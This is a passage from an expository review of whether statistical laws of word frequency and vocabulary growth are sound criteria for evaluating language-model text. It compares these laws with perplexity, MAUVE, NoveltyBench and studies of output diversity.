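A token exponent near 1 is therefore weak evidence that a model writes like a person. The six models that shared a Mandelbrot curve may have done so partly because the researchers used the same tokenizer for all of them.

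Counting tokens instead of words can also hide real differences. In the books Mikhaylovskiy studied, the average Heaps exponent for words was 0.81 in English and 0.92 in Russian, but for tokens it was 0.80 and 0.81. The tokenizer splits many Russian words into a stem and an ending, both of which soon recur. Counting tokens could hide a model's shortage of rare words in the same way.

The choice of words as the unit also affects the measurement. Mikhaylovskiy mentions an experiment that split text at every letter "e" instead of at spaces. The pieces still roughly followed Zipf's law, with an exponent of 0.77. Fehr and colleagues found that leaving out punctuation changed their Heaps exponents slightly and made them less certain.

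### Checks for a comparison

Before a gap between human and model text can count as evidence about the model, a study needs to rule out the other causes:

1. Match the texts in language, genre and subject. Give the model as many different prompts as there are human topics, and include a collection by one human author as well as one by many.
2. Cut all texts to the same number of running words before counting, then repeat the measurement at another length. If the gap disappears or changes sign, report it as a property of that length.
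3. Clean and split all texts in the same way. Count words as well as tokens, and check whether misspellings account for the human tail.
4. Use one fitting method and fix the range in advance. Fit common and rare words separately, and report the constants c and k and the number of distinct words along with the exponents.
5. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole texts, since resampling single words treats them as independent. For one long text, generate several from the same settings.
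6. For laws of word order, use the same segment length and the same way of turning words into numbers, and measure shuffled versions of both texts.
7. Divide the human authors at random into two groups, measure the gap between the groups, and repeat this many times. The gap between people and the model should be larger than nearly all of these. In HC3, ChatGPT's Heaps exponent was 0.017 below the human one, and without such a comparison nobody can tell whether two groups of people would differ by as much.

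## Are the laws sound criteria for evaluating models?

The laws are more useful for exposing particular failures than for ranking models. A sound criterion should detect known defects, be unaffected by harmless differences, predict quality, and be hard to meet without improving the text. None of the laws meets all four requirements, and a developer who adjusted a model until its text matched the exponent found in human text could easily make its writing worse.

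### The case for looking beyond perplexity

The standard score for a language model is its perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) on human text not used in its training. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A low perplexity shows that a model predicts well overall, but it doesn't show which properties of the language the model has learned.

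In *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity*, Meister and Cotterell (2021) proposed testing whether generated text has the statistical tendencies of human text. They trained two transformers, a convolutional network and an LSTM on English Wikipedia. They also built a trigram model, which picks each word according to what followed the previous two words in the training text. Each model generated a million texts by each of three methods: ordinary sampling, nucleus sampling, and beam sampling, which repeatedly samples possible continuations and keeps the five most probable.

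To compare two sets of word frequencies, they used the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and can't exceed 1. They measured each collection's distance both from its own best-fitting Zipf curve and from human text, using the 10,000 most common words.

| Text | Distance from its own Zipf curve | Distance from human text |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.148 | – |
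| Better transformer, ordinary sampling | 0.150 | 0.004 |
| Better transformer, beam sampling | 0.170 | 0.024 |
| LSTM, ordinary sampling | 0.147 | 0.016 |
| Trigram, ordinary sampling | 0.151 | 0.005 |
| Trigram, beam sampling | 0.119 | 0.251 |

The trigram model with beam sampling fits Zipf's law better than human text does, although Meister and Cotterell judged its writing the worst of all and its word frequencies are by far the furthest from the human ones. They therefore warn against using a good fit to Zipf's law as a sign that a model writes like people. Comparing a model's text with human text avoids this mistake, but with ordinary sampling, the trigram model comes almost as close to human text as the transformer does, because it takes its word frequencies straight from the training text.

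Other tendencies gave different rankings. The transformers with nucleus sampling came closest to human vocabulary growth, but every model moved further from it as texts got longer. The LSTM with ordinary sampling came closest to human text in text length and in the proportions of symbols and common grammatical words, even though its perplexity was 49, about twice the better transformer's. These tests therefore measure something that perplexity doesn't. The models had at most 315 million parameters, so the rankings are now mainly of historical interest. Meister and Cotterell also note that they tested only one collection in one language.

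Such tests have practical advantages too. They need human text for comparison, but they don't need a correct answer to each prompt or a second model as a judge. Anyone can recount the words and see where a difference comes from. The tests also suit texts that are too long for people to rate in large numbers. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* points out that most evaluations rely on tasks or short contexts. Some differences appear only in longer texts, such as the growing repetitiveness that Hadad and colleagues found in model text.

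### Defects and harmless differences

Vocabulary growth reveals when a long text is stuck in a loop, and a low Taylor exponent reveals when a text doesn't develop topics. Zipf's law is the weakest test, because it did not detect the loops that Holtzman and colleagues found in beam-search text.

No law based on word counts can detect a false statement, because such laws don't depend on which word is which. If someone swapped "north" and "south" throughout a guidebook, its directions would be wrong, but its Zipf, Heaps and Taylor exponents would stay the same.

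Tests based on the laws also detect differences that are not defects, such as those between languages or between speech and writing. As Fehr and colleagues note, research on Heaps' law has relied heavily on literary works, so a good chat answer may fall outside the range that people think of as human.

Even within literature, a text can fail these tests by design. Massaro cites Samuel Beckett's short prose work *Lessness*, which uses 166 distinct words in its first half and no new ones in its second. Mikhaylovskiy's ratio R would be 0 for this text, as it would for text from a model stuck in a loop. Massaro also found that *Lessness* had a smaller share of distinct words and phrases than any of the model texts he examined. A departure from ordinary prose on this measure can therefore come from either a broken model or a deliberate choice like Beckett's. Matching texts by genre and length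 removes many harmless differences, but it can't remove those an author intended.

### Do exponents predict quality?

Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, asked people to compare pairs of web-page continuations, each up to 256 tokens long. The continuations came from GPT-2 models of four sizes, each used with ordinary and nucleus sampling, which gives eight settings. The researchers ranked the settings separately by how human-like, interesting and sensible people found the text. They checked how well several automatic measures reproduced each ranking, using rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement.

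| Measure | Human-like | Interesting | Sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zipf exponent | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Perplexity of the generated text | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Share of distinct four-word sequences | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| MAUVE | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

MAUVE, the researchers' own measure, uses a neural network to compare a collection of model texts with a collection of human ones. The Zipf exponent does well for such a simple statistic at predicting which text seems human, but worse at predicting which text people find interesting or sensible. With only eight settings, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant, so the values of 0.52 and 0.69 could be due to chance.

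The exponent can also favor a model that people like less. With nucleus sampling, the second-smallest GPT-2 matched the human exponent to two decimal places, but people clearly preferred the two larger models. None of the study's eight settings was likely to produce many loops, so it also left out the kind of bad text on which Zipf's law performs worst.

Holtzman and colleagues used a score called HUSE, which combines people's ratings of how typical a text seems with the model's own probabilities. The score is high when a classifier using both can't tell model text from human text. Three of their settings had the same Zipf exponent, 0.96, but their HUSE scores were 0.19 when sampling from the 40 most likely tokens, 0.79 at a temperature of 0.9, and 0.94 when sampling from the 640 most likely tokens.

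The Hurst exponent did predict quality in Alabdulmohsin and Steiner's experiment, though only as rated by a model.

### Meeting a law without improving the text

Randomly typed text can follow Zipf's law without meaning anything. Developers have more realistic ways to satisfy a law, such as choosing the temperature that gives the right exponent. However, this produced incoherent text with GPT-2, and in other models a higher temperature reduced accuracy.

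Pillutla and colleagues showed that a single statistic is easy to exploit. They filled the first 15 per cent of each text with random tokens, then chose the rest to keep the text's perplexity as close as possible to that of human text. The result was nonsense, but its perplexity differed from the human value by only 0.05, compared with 1.54 for nucleus sampling, which produced far better text. The Zipf exponent of the nonsense text was also within 0.03 of the human value, although the method did not target it.

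Another way is to generate many texts and keep those that fit the laws best. Wang and colleagues tried this after comparing GPT-3.5 with people on eight laws, including Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws, Menzerath's law (longer sentences tend to have shorter words) and Benford's law (numbers start with 1 more often than with 9), which they applied to sentence lengths. Most of the exponents were close, and they concluded that the model's text and human text were largely equivalent. But in one of the three datasets, a measure of how much the correlation structure varies was 0.07 for GPT-3.5 and 0.27 for people. In the same dataset, the model's Heaps exponent was 0.045 higher, though the size of that gap is uncertain because the model's collection had twice as many words.

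They then used the laws to select training data for programs that classify reports of industrial hazards. They started with 50 reports for each of three tasks, had GPT-4 reword every report ten times, and kept the five versions that fit the eight laws best. Averaging their test results over four classifiers and three tasks shows how much the selection contributed:

| Training data | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
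|---|---|
| Original reports plus five random rewordings of each | 6.6 |
| Original reports plus five chosen by an entropy-based rule | 7.4 |
| Original reports plus five chosen by the laws | 8.1 |

Most of the gain came from having more text. Selection by the laws added about 1.5 points over random choice, and the entropy-based rule achieved roughly half of that. The improvement was consistent across all 12 combinations, so the selection probably helped. But the reworded reports that Wang and colleagues print are all under 200 words, far too short to measure clustering or long-range correlation reliably. Wang and colleagues also give higher scores to texts that closely fit each law's formula, a criterion that favoured the worst text in Meister and Cotterell's experiment. The selected texts made slightly better training data for this purpose, but the results don't show whether they were better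 written or more human.

### Comparing human and model samples directly

MAUVE compares two collections of text without assuming any law. Pillutla and colleagues generated 5,000 texts in each setting and calculated the score in four steps:

1. Use a language model, such as GPT-2 Large, to turn every human and model text into a vector.
2. Sort all the vectors into about 500 clusters of similar texts.
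3. Count what share of the human texts (P) and of the model texts (Q) falls into each cluster.
4. Compare both P and Q with mixtures of the two, λP + (1 − λ)Q, for many values of λ between 0 and 1, and combine the results into one score.

The score is close to 0 for very different collections and 1 for identical ones. It falls if a model writes texts that people would not write or fails to write texts that they would. A model that wrote only sports reports, even excellent ones, would lose points for every cluster it left empty.

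MAUVE, which gives higher scores to text that is closer to human text, catches failures that a Zipf exponent misses. For the largest GPT-2, the exponent differed from the human value by 0.02 both with ordinary sampling and when the model always chose the most likely token, which made the text repetitive. MAUVE scored the ordinary samples 0.88 and the repetitive text 0.02. The score also fell steadily as generated texts got longer, as it should if the text becomes less coherent with length.

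But MAUVE depends on the network that produces the vectors. Replacing GPT-2 with RoBERTa left the ranking of settings almost unchanged, although MAUVE then penalized repetitive text less. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) reports poor results when the comparison uses short word sequences instead of a network's vectors. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) found that the clusters respond to changes in syntax and coherence but not to several surface changes. A shortage of rare words might therefore show up in a Zipf curve but leave MAUVE nearly unchanged. The experiments also stopped at 1,024 tokens, about 750 words, whereas researchers have measured the laws in whole novels. A low MAUVE score also doesn't show what is wrong with the text.

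Comparing the full distribution of an interpretable measure gives more detail. Ju, Blix and Williams (2025), in *Domain Regeneration*, had instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models continue Wikipedia articles and news stories, and answer questions from a forum for simple explanations. On most measures of grammar and reading difficulty, the models' texts varied less than the human texts and had fewer extreme values. In news, the average reading difficulty was about the same for both, so comparing only the averages would have shown no difference.

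Length could explain some of this, because the models' news articles were longer and a score averaged over a longer article tends to vary less. But reading difficulty also varied less in the models' forum answers, which were much shorter than the human ones.

### Counting different answers

A collection can match human text closely even if the model gives the same answer to everyone who asks the same question. MAUVE can also fail to detect this repetition if the collection has only one text per prompt. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tests for it directly with 1,100 prompts that should have many good answers, such as a request for a riddle or for the name of an African capital. Each model answers every prompt ten times at a temperature of 1. Two answers count as different if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so the same story with new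 character names counts as a repeat.

A second score, utility, takes quality into account. It assumes that a user who has seen one answer asks for another with probability 0.8, and that a repeat is worth nothing. Ten different answers, each rated 8 out of 10, would give a utility of 8. If all ten were the same, only the first would count, and the utility would be about 1.8. These are the results for some of the 20 models:

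| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Larger models in the same family often gave fewer different answers. The smallest Llama gave the most, but its low utility shows that many were poor. None of the laws would reveal that a model had written the same story ten times in different words. A vocabulary curve would, however, show that a novel repeats itself for 300 pages, which NoveltyBench would miss because it would count the whole novel as one answer.

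NoveltyBench also needs a trained classifier to decide which answers differ, and the classifier agreed with people on only 79 of 100 test pairs. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) compared the classifier with other measures on 105 pairs of GPT-4o's answers, each labelled "same" or "different" by 11 people. The classifier's correlation with the majority label was 0.60, slightly below that of a simple measure of shared vocabulary (0.63). The correlation was 0.78 for a measure that compares vectors representing meaning, and 0.90 to 0.94 for models given the kind of difference that mattered for each task.

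Jain and colleagues argue that the value of variety depends on the task. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many good answers, but "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has only one. Two solutions to a maths problem should differ in method but not in result, and two stories should differ in plot or setting as well as wording. Their study had only 15 pairs for each kind of task, so the results for single tasks are rough. But vocabulary was a particularly poor guide for questions with one correct answer (a correlation of 0.25), because two answers can state the same fact in different words.

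Measures of sameness also need a fair baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a claim that models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts. The original research had compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, and by that standard any two answers to the same question will look alike. With a stricter baseline, much of the similarity disappeared but some remained. They also found that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured diversity. NoveltyBench partly addresses the baseline problem by including eight human answers to each of 100 prompts. Although the eight people all worked or studied at one institution, their answers varied more than those of most models.

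### Is human text the right target?

Some uses of generated text depend on its matching human text. Synthetic training data, for example, needs to keep the rare words and constructions that tend to disappear when models learn from other models' output. Similarly, people simulated by a model should differ from each other as much as real people do, but in Qiu and colleagues' word-fluency test, the models varied far less. Large departures from human distributions are defects in both cases. The laws can reveal some of these defects, but text from a simulated population could match the human Zipf exponent even if the opinions in it didn't match those of the real population.

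An assistant has a different purpose. Nobody wants it to imitate people's spelling mistakes, even if that would bring its Zipf curve closer to theirs. *HumT DumT* (2025) found that users tend to prefer text with a less human-like tone. Some felt that phrases like "happy to help" added words without information, and that "I can imagine that feeling" was misleading when it came from a model. This shows that more human-like text is not always better, though it doesn't justify an unusual Heaps exponent, because tone is separate from word statistics. Pillutla and colleagues also acknowledge risks in rewarding systems for imitating people.

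In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) go further and argue that post-training makes better use of the variety that remains. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on maths, coding, sentence completion and stories. Each model answered each prompt 100 times, with 100 prompts per task. For every prompt, they calculated the correlation between answer length and entropy per token, the model's average uncertainty about the next token.

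In base models this correlation was mostly negative, so longer answers were more predictable per token. It rose after instruction tuning in 11 of 12 comparisons, for example from −0.41 to 0.61 for Qwen on coding. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the longer answers of tuned models carry more information instead of becoming redundant. They add that many diversity studies ignore length, and that this can make a tuned model's longer answers look less varied than they are.

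The point about length is sound, but "information" here means unpredictability. A string of random words has very high entropy but conveys nothing. The researchers acknowledge that their measures don't capture whether an answer is true or whether people prefer it. Part of the rise may reflect fewer repetitive long answers.

Their results also confirm a large loss of choice. The branching factor fell in all 12 comparisons, and by more than half in most of them. Total entropy, which covers both the length and the content of an answer, rose by 29 per cent for Gemma's stories. But the published averages imply that these stories grew from about 330 to 1,120 tokens, and a longer story accumulates entropy from every small choice of wording, even if the plot is always the same.

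Cheng and colleagues also found that, after tuning, the diversity of meaning among answers depends about three times as strongly on entropy per token (the coefficient is 2.01 instead of 0.69). They see this as a more efficient use of uncertainty. However, the steeper relation also makes diversity fall faster as entropy drops, and tuning usually lowers entropy. At the same length and average entropy, the tuned models' answers were already less diverse in meaning than the base models'.

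A more informative answer also doesn't help someone who wants a different one. Zhang and colleagues point out that five people asked for a joke would probably tell five different jokes, and that users with different tastes need real alternatives. The Olmo 3 assistants, whose answers lost about two thirds of their variety in meaning, could therefore be better for a user who reads one answer but worse for one who asks for ten. Most benchmarks can't detect this trade-off. Zhang and colleagues examined 67 benchmark papers from two recent conferences and found that over 90 per cent scored only a single answer or the best one.
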